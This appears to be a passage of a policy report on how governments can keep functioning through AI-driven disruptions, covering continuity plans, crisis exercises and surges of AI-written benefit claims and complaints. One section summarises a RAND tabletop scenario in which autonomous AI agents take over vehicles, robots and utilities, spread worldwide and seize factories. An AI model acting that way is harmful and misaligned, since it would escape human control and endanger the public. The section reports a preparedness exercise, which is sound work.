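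The clauses generally let a legislature provide for temporary successors to unavailable officials and take other steps to keep state and local government running. Some also let legislators set aside other requirements of the state constitution. Florida's clause, *Enemy Attack*, allows this "only to the extent necessary to meet the emergency". Washington State's clause lists the rules that legislators may set aside, including those on where the legislature sits, how many members make a quorum and how bills pass.

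The triggers also differ. Florida's provision requires an enemy attack. Michigan's *Continuity of government in emergencies* (1963) is narrower, applying only to a disaster in the state caused by an enemy attack on the United States. It also requires elections as soon as possible for any elective office with a temporary holder. New York's *Continuity of state and local governmental operations in periods of emergency* is broader, covering an enemy attack or a disaster, "natural or otherwise".

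Legislatures have rarely invoked these clauses, so courts have not had to decide which events trigger them or how much power they give. Frazier wants scholars to work out what the clauses mean, and states to amend unclear ones, before an emergency. He thinks this has become more urgent because governors in many states lost legal and popular support for sweeping emergency action during COVID-19, while many legislatures gained authority. If the clauses remain unclear, a court might first interpret a state's clause in the middle of an emergency, while reviewing a law that an incomplete legislature passed under altered rules.

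Most of the wording fits an AI shock poorly. If a hostile state used AI to disable Florida's payment systems, lawyers could argue that this was an enemy attack. If residents used chatbots to send the state ten times as many claims, there would be no enemy. New York's "or otherwise" might cover that, if a court accepted that an unmanageable workload is a disaster. Officials who were at work but overwhelmed would not be "unavailable" in any normal sense, so the power to appoint successors would not apply and the state would have to rely on the vaguer power to adopt other measures.

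Widening every trigger would solve that problem but create a worse one, because a majority could then declare a disaster over a backlog and suspend parts of the constitution. Washington's approach looks safer because legislators can set aside only the rules on a fixed list, even though the trigger includes a "catastrophic incident" as well as an attack. A state that wanted to cover AI could widen the trigger further and keep the list short.

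### When every official is still at their desk

FEMA's 2024 directive gives examples of events that might activate a federal continuity plan, including hostile action by a foreign state, a cyber incident, a terrorism alert, severe weather, a power or IT failure, a blocked building and missing staff. All of these threaten to deprive the agency of something it needs, but an AI shock may not. The table applies FEMA's examples to six AI shocks of this kind. Its judgements are inferences, because FEMA has not published a test of its plans against these cases.

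| AI shock | Would a plan activate? | What would help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud service that runs payments fails | Yes, as an IT outage | Backup systems and records | A way to pay people if the replacement depends on the same supplier |
| AI-written claims double in six months | Probably not, since staff and systems all work | Ranked functions; partial devolution | A trigger based on workload |
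| A cloned voice tells a regional office that headquarters is out of action | Possibly, and wrongly | Written orders of succession | A second, independent way to confirm the message |
| Software wrongly refuses valid claims for months | No, because output looks normal | Dated copies of records | A trigger based on errors |
| Officials approve whatever an AI system recommends | No | Written delegations | A limit on the system's authority |
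| Payroll tax income falls for several years | No | Very little | A decision by the legislature |

Orders of succession help least in most of these cases, because they determine who takes charge when somebody is missing. Delegations of authority are more useful. FEMA requires a delegation to state its limits, when it starts and ends, and whether the holder can pass the authority on, and these requirements would suit an automated system as well as a deputy. An agency that wrote such a delegation for its claims software might discover that nobody had decided how much authority the software should have.

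Passive triggers, which let staff at a devolution site take over when they can't reach their leaders, are sensible after a bomb but could become a weakness. Someone could use forged calls and a network attack to make it look as if the leaders had been lost when they were alive and working. Two offices might then issue conflicting orders, each backed by a legal document. Requiring confirmation over a separate channel would reduce the risk but also slow down a real transfer of authority, so staff must be able to complete the check in minutes.

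A deeper problem with devolution is that it depends on finding an office the disruption hasn't reached, and planners look for one by distance. Distance protects an office in Colorado from a hurricane in Florida, but a chatbot that helps people write benefit claims works equally well in both states. If the two offices use the same AI model, they will also share its faults. FEMA suggests devolving some functions to relieve overwhelmed staff after an incident, which would work for a surge that hit one agency or one state. In a national surge, the receiving office would be just as busy. Agencies would need to choose partners much less by distance than by whether they have different work, software or suppliers.

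### Rewriting triggers, recovery times and supplier rules

Nothing on FEMA's list ever happens in the invented office, where claims grow slightly faster than decisions. The size of the backlog would be a better trigger. If the agency had agreed beforehand to activate its plan when the backlog reached one week's work, it would do so in the seventh month, with about 1,300 claims waiting. A seasonal peak can set off this kind of trigger by mistake, so the rule could require the backlog to stay above the limit for several weeks.

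Continuity plans also need a maximum tolerable wait alongside maximum tolerable downtime. The office in that example has no downtime and decides more claims every month, yet people wait longer and longer. Plans need a maximum error rate too, measured from a sample of decisions that experienced staff check by hand. Such a limit could have stopped a scheme like Robodebt much earlier.

Ranking functions by how much downtime they can tolerate also puts legality at risk, because it favors postponing appeals and inspections, which can stop for a day without disaster. In a hurricane, the agency resumes them a few weeks later and little is lost. During an AI surge that lasts two years, an agency that kept postponing appeals would lose its main way of finding out that its decisions were wrong. Planners should treat some capacity for appeals as essential from the start, even though it slows everything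 else down.

FEMA's rules on suppliers are a good start. FEMA tells organisations to protect their own data in case a commercial service disappears, and its 2024 directive requires agencies to write continuity terms covering at least 30 days into their contracts. In its 2023 framework, FEMA also warns against relying on a few vendors, using the example of a fuel shortage at a handful of suppliers that could disrupt emergency services and government offices together. But AI models are harder to replace than fuel, since another company's diesel works in the same generator. Moving to another model could be as laborious as the change of cloud provider that Tran describes, and 30 days is long enough to wait out a breakdown but probably too short to make such a move. An agency could rehearse the switch, time it, and refuse any contract with a notice period shorter than the switch takes. Suppliers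 will charge for longer notice, and a bankrupt supplier can't provide it, so the most important functions also need fallback capacity, meaning staff, records and procedures that work without the automated system.

Most plans also have no suitable way to end the response to an AI shock. After a storm, reconstitution ends when staff are back in a working building. If claims have doubled because everyone now has a capable chatbot, they won't drop back down. FEMA describes the last phase as "establishing a new normal", which allows for permanent change, but an agency can't hire hundreds of staff or simplify an entitlement on its own authority. One solution would be to let a workload activation run for the usual 30 days and then require the agency's head to report to the legislature, which could pay for more staff, change the law or accept longer waits. Otherwise the agency could run on emergency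 priorities for years without legislators ever voting on which services to neglect.

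## What does research on past crises say about plans, rehearsals and improvisation?

According to *The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017), a chapter that draws together several decades of research on how officials respond to emergencies, plans work best for events that follow a familiar pattern, such as floods, and help less as uncertainty rises. Existing continuity plans fit AI shocks poorly, so governments also need to train people to handle surprises, hold rehearsals, and fix the problems those rehearsals reveal.

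### What leaders have to do

Leaders have to detect a threat before they can manage it, but the scraps of information that later look like warnings are hard to tell from noise at the time. Boin and colleagues say it helps to have experienced staff who can sense when a familiar process is going wrong, and an organisation that tolerates false alarms and encourages people to admit mistakes.

Leaders then have to work out what is happening. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators misread a minor fault and followed a procedure meant for a different problem. When the trouble continued, they repeated the procedure and made the fault worse. Similarly, if a benefits office's software began flagging honest claimants, managers might mistake the rising count for a wave of fraud and tighten the checks.

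Decisions in a crisis usually involve unpleasant trade-offs, and junior officials make many of the important ones. Delegation tends to help because people close to a problem can adapt faster. But public bodies exist to do routine work fairly, lawfully and efficiently, while a crisis calls for flexibility, spare capacity and sometimes breaking the rules. A response that breaks the rules can look effective but fail the legality part of the four-part test.

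Leaders also have to explain the crisis, account for what they did, and learn from it. Others offer competing explanations, and inquiries easily turn into a search for someone to blame. How well a leader comes out of an inquiry can depend more on political skill than on competence. Boin and colleagues consider learning one of the least developed parts of crisis management, partly because leaders have a stake in which lessons people draw.

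The list comes mostly from case studies of Western democracies, and it doesn't show how much each task contributes to a good outcome. It also barely covers how repeated crises affect a political system. *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands* (Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers, 2024) describes a "centralization reflex". After a fireworks factory exploded in 2000 and a bar fire killed 14 young people months later, the Dutch government pooled local emergency services into 25 regions. After two political murders, it created a national counterterrorism coordinator, whose responsibilities soon spread well beyond terrorism. Newspapers used the word "crisis" about policy more and more often from 2006, without a matching rise in disasters. The chapter interprets one country's experience and does not prove that talk of crisis caused the centralisation, but it is a reason to be careful about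 calling every AI problem an emergency.

### Changing the method and keeping the purpose

When a plan doesn't fit a crisis, officials have to improvise, and some improvisations are much better than others. *The COVID-19 pandemic as a game changer for public administration and leadership* (Ansell, Sørensen and Torfing, 2021) defines robust governance as the ability to maintain a public function, goal or value through disruption by changing how the government pursues it.

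In *Robust governance in turbulent times*, Ansell, Sørensen and colleagues (2024) contrast robust governance with two fashionable ideas, agility and resilience. An agile company can change everything, including what it sells, as long as it makes a profit, but a court can't give up deciding cases. Resilience, in its narrower sense, means returning to the old arrangements, which a permanent rise in benefit claims would make impossible.

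The 2021 article lists six strategies, each with examples from the pandemic:

- Scalability means moving people and money to where demand has risen. Some countries set up job banks of retired health workers and trainees.
- Prototyping means trying a rough solution, checking the results and revising it, as governments did with their infection rules.
- Modularisation means splitting a response into parts, such as testing, distancing and economic support, that officials can recombine.
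- Bounded autonomy means setting a national goal and letting local bodies adapt it, as schools did when they reopened.
- Bricolage means making do with what is available. Large companies switched production lines to face masks.
- Strategic polyvalence means designing a measure that can later serve other purposes. Virus tests helped to trace contacts, screen nurses and estimate the spread of infection.

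The 2024 book tells fictional stories based on real experiences. In one, a lockdown prevented a job centre from holding the interviews that the law required, so its staff interviewed unemployed people on walks in a park. A useful way to reconcile improvisation with the law is to treat the legal duty as fixed and the method as open, as the staff did. A benefits agency could likewise preserve the right of appeal while changing how it hears appeals.

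The evidence for robust governance is still limited. Its proponents illustrate the strategies with successes and don't compare governments that adapted with governments that kept to their plans. ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, stresses in a summary of related work by Ansell, Sørensen and Torfing that a quick response depends on skills and resources built up over a long time. An agency that has cut its spare staff will therefore have little capacity to improvise.

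### Plans that mainly reassure

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke made a harsher criticism of planning. Clarke looked at plans for nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and giant oil spills, and concluded that many had no chance of working. These "fantasy documents", as Clarke called them, served as symbols of control that reassured the public and the organisations that wrote them.

The plan for oil spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound called for equipment to reach a damaged tanker within about five hours. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the response barge was out of service and took more than twice that long to arrive.

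Reports written after a disaster can have the same fault. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that many "lessons learned" documents are written to prove that somebody in authority has acted, and that it is hard to test whether anyone learned anything.

Clarke chose disasters that planners had little or no experience of, so the argument doesn't apply to every plan. Agencies use hurricane plans regularly, for example, and can see where they fail. AI shocks are closer to Clarke's cases. One way to tell a working plan from a fantasy is to ask when staff last carried it out and how long it took. Timing staff as they pay pensions without their usual software gives an agency evidence that it can do so, which a written target does not.

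### Two rehearsals before COVID-19

Britain and the United States both rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in the four years before COVID-19. More than 950 people took part in Britain's Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016, including ministers, health officials, local emergency planners and staff from six prisons. They mostly worked from their usual desks, by phone and email, and the exercise was organized around four simulated meetings of the government's emergency committee. In the scenario, up to half the population caught the disease and 200,000 to 400,000 people died.

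Public Health England, which ran the exercise, concluded in its *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) that the UK's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. Nobody had an overview of the plans. Some referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some arrangements existed only in the memories of staff who had worked through the 2009 swine flu. Local teams relied on a few specialists whom every area would need at once. They also doubted that care homes and other social care could take the patients hospitals planned to discharge.

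The government did act on some of this. In October 2020 it told Parliament that Cygnus had led officials to draft a pandemic influenza bill, which they could quickly adapt for COVID-19 (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 20th October 2020*, 2020). Parliament had passed the resulting Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020.

Social care went much worse. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many of them without a Covid test. In 2022 the High Court found the government's policy unlawful because it had not advised homes to isolate new arrivals without symptoms. Cygnus had identified the problem of capacity but not infection, though a proper follow-up would have brought together the people responsible for both.

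According to *About Exercise Cygnus*, published by the health department (DHSC), the government accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. But evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic showed that officials had completed only eight by June 2020. A government analysis released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matches each lesson to an existing programme, which can easily make work look finished. Nearly two years after Cygnus, a paper in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *PPP* (2023) proposed that a planning board postpone the next tabletop exercise, schedule a national one for 2022, and close outstanding lessons "where appropriate". Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal were also taking up staff.

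Secrecy made this easier, as the government published the Cygnus report only in October 2020. The inquiry heard that local councils had not received the report's lessons, according to Peters in *Lloyd*, a local government magazine article.

The exercise also had limits that better follow-up would not have fixed. It covered only influenza, began in the seventh week of the outbreak, and did not address how to stop the disease from spreading. The inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

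The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved federal departments, 12 states and many hospitals. In its scenario, a new influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants could not agree which federal department was in charge, and found that the country could not make enough masks and other supplies. The health department's draft report, dated October 2019, was marked not for disclosure, but the *New York Times* revealed it in March 2020. The White House said it had responded with an executive order on flu vaccines. It had very little time to do more, because the COVID-19 virus reached the United States by January 2020. That spring the country ran short of masks, and in March the White House moved the lead role from the health department to FEMA.

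Officials in both countries foresaw serious problems and mostly failed to fix them, but in South Korea, an exercise did lead to action. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen disease specialists worked through an imaginary case of a family that returned from China with an unknown pneumonia, and devised a method for identifying the virus that they used weeks later. The participants were the people who would do this work in a real outbreak, and a deadly outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015 had already made the subject a priority. People remember these three exercises because a pandemic followed, so we can't judge from them how often rehearsals find the right problem.

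### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

Governments preparing for an AI emergency have mostly rehearsals to learn from. Some of the most detailed public accounts come from RAND, an American research organisation that has run a series of exercises on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

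Each two-hour session has 10 to 16 participants and requires no preparation. In these runs, the participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser, experts briefed the group, and notetakers recorded the discussion.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators confirm that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and are seizing factories, and their goals are unknown.

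Participants wanted different responses depending on who or what they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war that called for military moves to deter it around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible because the country could not prepare to fight China while relying on its help.

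Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous machines, but they had no plan for carrying them out. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or how to reach the companies that owned them. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone networks. The two groups that discussed public messaging could not agree on whether citizens should help by destroying robots.

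These sessions are good at showing that a plan is missing. If people with long government experience can't say who would order a data centre to disconnect, somebody should find out, even if the sample is small. Different groups also ran into the same difficulties, which adds some weight to the findings.

The sessions can't show how likely such an attack is, what a real cabinet would do or which response would work. Nobody scored them, and RAND's analysts drew the findings from notes. The analysts also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Participants could ask for things without giving anything up, so they asked for a lot. The facilitators invited them to discuss who was behind the attack, so it isn't surprising that every group considered this important. The incompatible responses are more informative because they were unprompted.

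According to the published breakdown, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the last run. The third run had one official and 11 analysts. Nobody represented a court, a legislature or a benefits office, so the exercise tested crisis decisions at the top, not whether the rest of the government could keep working. Cygnus, which included local planners and prisons, tested much more of that.

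RAND has since published other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI and an American company that says it has succeeded. Participants who feared falling behind China wanted to speed up, while those who feared the technology itself were more open to an understanding with China, so the advice depended heavily on who took part. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 people about an AI-designed virus, in which participants gave priority to better disease surveillance.

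*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the most useful later exercise for other countries. Fifteen to 20 senior officials took part in each of three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional, government-funded AI model for mass cyberattacks. Officials had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. They also spent time debating whether the situation was a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold for one.

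RAND reports running hundreds of simulations. Girven, a RAND researcher, says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun their scenario with some of the missing capabilities in place to see whether they help, which would be a better test than asking people what they want.

### Expert reserves

One remedy for the shortage of specialists is a reserve of trained people whom the government can call on when its own staff run out. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends a larger pool of AI expertise in the US government. RAND's participants noted that most of that talent works for private companies, so a reserve would have to draw on those companies' staff.

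Michigan created a corps of volunteer security experts in 2013 to respond to cyberattacks, but could deploy them only after the governor had declared a state of emergency. Years passed without a deployment, and a 2017 law eased that requirement.

A reserve can also look bigger than it is. The government built London's Nightingale hospital in 2020 with room for thousands of beds, but it treated only 54 patients in the first wave, partly because the nurses it needed were already busy elsewhere. Similarly, if three agencies list the same AI engineer, they will have to share that engineer in a national surge.

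Reservists need contracts, security checks and legal authority before the emergency. Those from AI companies should not assess their employer's products. Giving outsiders access to benefit or court records also reduces privacy, so the law should limit what they can see and for how long.

### Thresholds for action

Agreed thresholds would have saved the European officials some of their debate, but the 2009 swine flu pandemic shows the danger of making thresholds too automatic. Several governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The declaration depended on how widely the virus had spread, not on how many people it killed. The disease turned out to be mild for most people, and governments ended up with millions of unwanted doses.

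Low thresholds should therefore trigger small steps that officials can reverse, such as calling a meeting, publishing workload figures or alerting the reserve. Anything that suspends rights or bypasses a legislature should need a vote. RAND's results also support basing thresholds on effects, such as the number of failed payments, because establishing who or what caused them may take weeks.

### Stress tests

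Bank stress tests rehearse a crisis on paper by estimating how much each bank would lose. In early 2009, American regulators applied the same hypothetical recession to the 19 largest US bank holding companies, and in May they published the results for each one. Ten had to raise about $75 billion in total within six months, and the Treasury promised to provide any capital they couldn't raise from investors. Confidence recovered, although other rescue measures helped. Europe's tests the next year were less demanding. Ireland's two biggest banks passed in July 2010, but by November the country needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks.

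A similar test for public agencies could estimate what would happen at each one if claims doubled in six months and its main AI supplier was unavailable for one of those months. For example, a hypothetical agency has 100 caseworkers who each decide ten claims a week. If claims rise steadily from 1,000 to 2,000 a week over 26 weeks, it ends up with about 13,000 undecided claims, or 13 weeks' work. If it can tolerate a backlog of four weeks' work, it must decide another 9,000 claims in that time, which would take about 35 extra caseworkers. This staffing gap is equivalent to a bank's missing capital, and legislators can decide whether to pay to fill it.

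The comparison has limits. Agencies have no investors to punish a bad result, and they may prepare only for the published scenario. The test has to measure errors and access as well as speed. Some results would help attackers, so agencies could give those to a legislative committee in private.

### A duty to publish and act

Rehearsals are of little use if officials can ignore the results. According to a summary by REHIS, Scotland's environmental health institute, the British inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body for preparedness. It also called for governments to publish the findings of every civil emergency exercise within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The UK government has listed its progress on each recommendation (UK Government, 2025), and the country held a large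 pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

The Dutch Safety Board, an independent investigator, has had legal power since 2005 to examine almost any safety incident. Its purpose is to find lessons, not to blame officials, but its reports have damaged political careers, according to Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers. That keeps leaders accountable, but it could make staff less willing to admit mistakes in a rehearsal. Reports on rehearsals could name the agency that has to fix a problem without naming the participants.

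Each lesson also needs a responsible official, a deadline and a second test, because agencies can mark a recommendation as closed when little has changed. If an agency takes 50 days to switch AI suppliers in a rehearsal but its contract allows only 30, the lesson should stay open until staff have made the switch within 30 days.

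## How can agencies keep up when AI multiplies claims and complaints?

Many public services can manage their work only because a large share of the people who could use them never apply. A stress test in which claims double is therefore more realistic than it will seem to an agency whose workload has barely changed for ten years.

### Why services depend on people not applying

Friction is the effort, cost or delay of dealing with government, which limits how many people make a request. It includes finding out that a benefit exists and whether you qualify, filling in forms, finding documents, and the stress of explaining your circumstances again to each new official. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO, explains that governments design services around an expected level of use, which allows for people who give up or never hear of the service.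 Budgets make the same allowance. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) points out that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions plans its benefit spending around past take-up, so it would need more money if everyone who qualified applied. In *Drowning in slop* (2026), the British policy writer Sam Freedman argues that the difficulty is often deliberate and that it helps governments ration demand.

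AI removes much of the effort of making a claim or complaint. A chatbot can explain the rules and write the letter. An AI agent, which can also act on its user's behalf, could collect the evidence and send the claim. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an agent whether his house was in a fair band for council tax, the British local property tax. The agent reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but estimates that it would have researched, written and submitted an appeal for about 12p.

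People are more likely to apply when the amount they could gain, multiplied by their chance of getting it, is worth more than the time and money it takes to apply. An appeal with a one-in-ten chance of saving a household £100 is worth about £10, and few people would give up an evening for that. If the appeal costs 12p and takes no time, it is worth making even at odds of one in 800. AI therefore brings in people with good claims who used to give up, along with many people whose claims are weak. People don't calculate this precisely, but making applications easier raised demand even before chatbots existed. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting city services that led to 33% more reports.

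By making claims easy to write, AI also undermines a signal that officials relied on. Most British services ask people to describe their circumstances and then decide whether to believe them. Loosemore (2026) says in *The end to governing in prose* that this system implicitly treats the effort of claiming as a rough sign of sincerity and need. It was never a good sign, because the people in most need are often the worst at filling in long forms, and their problems turn up later in another, more expensive service.

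About 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government, or around 2 billion requests a year by Freedman's estimate. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan collects 50 examples of such frictions, including those in public records requests and challenges to tax authorities, alongside job applications and insurance claims.

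### Evidence from 84 services

Agentic flooding occurs when AI increases the number or complexity of requests to a government service enough to strain it. In August 2026, Schmitz and colleagues published the broadest search for it so far. They examined the same 13 areas of government, from health to public records, in 12 countries. They chose countries that differ in region, administrative tradition and use of digital services, including Brazil, Japan, Estonia and the United States. An AI model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. AI models then researched and criticised each case over several rounds, and Schmitz checked the results by hand. Only 84 cases remained, from 11 of the 12 countries.

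A case had to pass three tests. First, AI had to have plausibly made requests easier to make, for example because a complaint form accepted text of any length. Second, evidence had to show that requests had changed to match. Third, the government or a reputable outside source, such as an established news outlet or a professional journal, had to have publicly blamed AI. The third test eliminated the most candidates. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

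The number of requests rose in 50 cases (60%), and requests became longer or more complex in 76 (90%). Both changes occurred in 42 cases. In 87% of the cases, people were using AI to write legally sophisticated text with little effort, then handling the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. They may have missed some, because staff can recognise a chatbot's writing style in a long letter but have no such clue when an agent only ticks boxes on a form.

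The researchers say the data can't show that AI caused any of the surges, or how common flooding is. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They still argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. That argument is weaker than it looks, because officials read the same news and it is more comfortable to blame chatbots than staff cuts or poor decisions. The researchers also searched specifically for surges linked to AI.

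Causes other than AI can easily produce a surge, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which takes complaints about banks and credit agencies, shows. Its public database grew from around 280,000 complaints in 2019 to more than 2.7 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. In the first half of 2025 complaints were 130% higher than a year earlier. Analysts interviewed for American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* gave several reasons, including financial hardship and the bureau's attention to payment apps. ProPublica also reports that more than half of the 2024 complaints about credit reporting brought the customer some relief, so an agency that dismissed such a surge as junk would turn away many people with good cases.

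Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate. They found overworked staff, requests for more money and calls to relax legal duties to respond, but nothing as serious as some earlier mass campaigns of public comments. The worst cases included Dutch objections to property tax valuations and several kinds of court claim. In all of these services, a successful request is worth money or forces officials to do work the law requires, and the difficulty of applying used to be the main limit on how many people applied.

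Reports from the second half of 2026 are consistent with this, with the same doubts about cause. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reported in November that Newport City Council in Wales was receiving a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints, which could also make it harder to see the important issues. The council's account is useful evidence of what its staff are dealing with, but it doesn't measure how much work AI has added. The Property Ombudsman, a British scheme that settles disputes with estate agents, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, according to Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*. The scheme links this partly to AI tools, but also to a new law on renters' rights and greater awareness of how to complain.

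Some of the largest increases are at bodies that correct other agencies' mistakes. The Scottish Information Commissioner says an 83% rise in appeals from people dissatisfied with responses to their public records requests puts enforcement of the law at risk (*Commissioner warns of FOI risk following 83% rise in appeals*). The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, the final stage for complaints about care in England, reports a 22% annual rise in complaints about adult social care (*Complaints about adult social care rise 22% annually*, 2026). Either increase would count among the 84 cases only if someone had blamed AI for it. Whatever the cause, an overloaded appeals body is less able to correct mistakes at the agencies it supervises.

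People may next automate the whole process of filing requests and appeals. Beckett (2026), in *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, describes struggling for months to get documents from the European Commission, then deciding to build an agent to do this. The agent was still unfinished in October. One journalist's project is weak evidence about the public at large, but anyone with a similar grievance could copy it.

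### How a small rise becomes a large backlog

A hypothetical agency can decide 1,000 cases a week and receives 950. AI raises the number of requests by 15%, to about 1,092 a week. Longer letters also make each case take 10% more time, so the same staff can decide only 909 a week (1,000 divided by 1.1). The backlog grows by about 183 cases a week, or some 9,500 in a year. At 909 decisions a week, someone who applies at the end of the year waits more than ten weeks for a decision that used to come almost immediately.

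Either change alone would produce a much smaller backlog. After a year, the agency would have about 4,800 undecided cases with only the extra requests, and about 2,100 with only the longer cases. The combined backlog is larger than the sum of these because the agency had spare capacity for 50 more cases a week, which it can use only once.

The general rule is simple. If *a* is the number of requests a week, *c* the number of cases staff can decide, *g* the growth in requests and *h* the growth in time per case, the backlog grows each week by

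*a* × (1 + *g*) − *c* ÷ (1 + *h*)

whenever that figure is positive. An agency this close to its limit starts to fall behind once its total work rises by just over 5%. To stop the backlog growing, it would need about 20% more caseworkers. To clear the backlog during the second year as well, it would need 40% more.

Those numbers don't include the benefits paid on the extra claims. If those claims succeed at the usual rate, spending on the benefit also rises by 15%, and hiring more caseworkers only makes the money run out sooner.

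### Four kinds of response

An agency in this position can make applying harder, offer less, change how the service works, or use AI to decide faster. The table gives a rough speed for each option, based partly on inference.

| Response | Speed | Legal position | Who loses out | Use in the 84 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, rate limits and identity checks | Days to months | Varies; fees for welfare claims are illegal in many places | People short of money, documents or digital skills | 14 (17%) |
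| Narrower entitlement | Months to years | Usually needs a vote in the legislature | Everyone near the new limit, including people who never used AI | No separate count |
| Redesigned forms and automatic payment | Years for large changes | Often needs new law, for example on sharing data | People with unusual lives or missing records | 13 (15%), all small changes |
| AI in processing | Weeks or months for one step | Laws often restrict automated decisions | People whose cases the software misreads | 21 (25%) |

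In 37 of the 84 cases, governments made no explicit response. Agencies can hire more people, which keeps judgement and appeals intact, but budgets are tight and new caseworkers need training. Reserve staff can help in a short emergency but can't fill a permanent gap.

### Making it harder to apply

There is good evidence that barriers such as fees quickly reduce demand. In 2013 the British government began charging people up to £1,200 to take a case to an employment tribunal. Claims fell by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise, so the fees deterred good claims at least as much as bad ones. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the fees were unlawful because they prevented access to justice. Employment claims rose by 39% in the year to March 2026, according to Freedman, which could make fees tempting again.

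In the invented agency, a fee would have to deter about one request in six to stop the backlog growing. Much of that sixth would come from people who could not afford the fee, whether or not they had used AI. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for public records requests, citing a wave of AI-written requests, and opposition parties called the plan undemocratic.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests one person can make, are fairer but solve a narrower problem. They stop a single campaigner from sending 500 requests but don't help when 15% more people each send one, as in the example. They also don't address longer or more complex requests, which were the most common change in the 84 cases.

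A rate limit also needs a reliable way to tell people apart. Schmitz and colleagues favour digital identity, an official way to prove who you are electronically, partly because it lets an agency fill in details it already holds. Over 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity. Among the 12 countries studied, Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and South Korea make it mandatory, so they could probably add rate limits much sooner than the other eight. Elsewhere, identity checks could exclude people without documents or smartphones. A country that starts building an identity system during a surge will finish too late.

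Barriers that rely on effort will gradually stop working. Loosemore notes that AI can already make convincing phone and video calls, and that it would be hard to ban a disabled person from using AI to deal with the state. An office that went back to long forms and phone queues would mostly deter people without a capable AI assistant. Detecting AI-written text would not help much either, since a claim written by a chatbot may still be true. The European Union requires AI companies to mark the text their models generate, but people can also run free models that add no mark.

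Existing legal powers, at least in the UK, were not designed for AI and fit the problem badly. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* explains that public bodies can refuse requests for information that would cost too much to answer, charge certain fees, and reject vexatious or repeated requests. But the cost limit, for example, counts only the time staff spend finding and extracting the information, not the time they spend interpreting a rambling ten-page request.

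A better barrier targets businesses that profit from filing many claims. In the Netherlands, companies were objecting to property valuations on homeowners' behalf and collecting fees. A narrow reform ended these fees for certain types of request, while homeowners could still object for themselves. This approach works only where a business is behind the surge, and it will matter less as people file with chatbots instead of through companies.

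### Offering less

Governments can also make claims less worthwhile by cutting payments, tightening rules or penalizing claims that fail. Better AI can't help claimants get around a lower payment. But the legislature usually has to agree, and these changes hurt people who were entitled to help and applied honestly. US welfare caseloads fell after the reforms of the 1990s, although a growing economy also contributed.

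Stricter eligibility rules may not reduce the work, because people just outside a new limit may still apply and have more reason to appeal. Penalties for failed claims deter weak claims more precisely, and some services already have a version of them. In England, a household that challenges its council tax band can end up in a higher one. But people who can't afford to lose may not risk even a good claim, so penalties deter the poor more than the rich.

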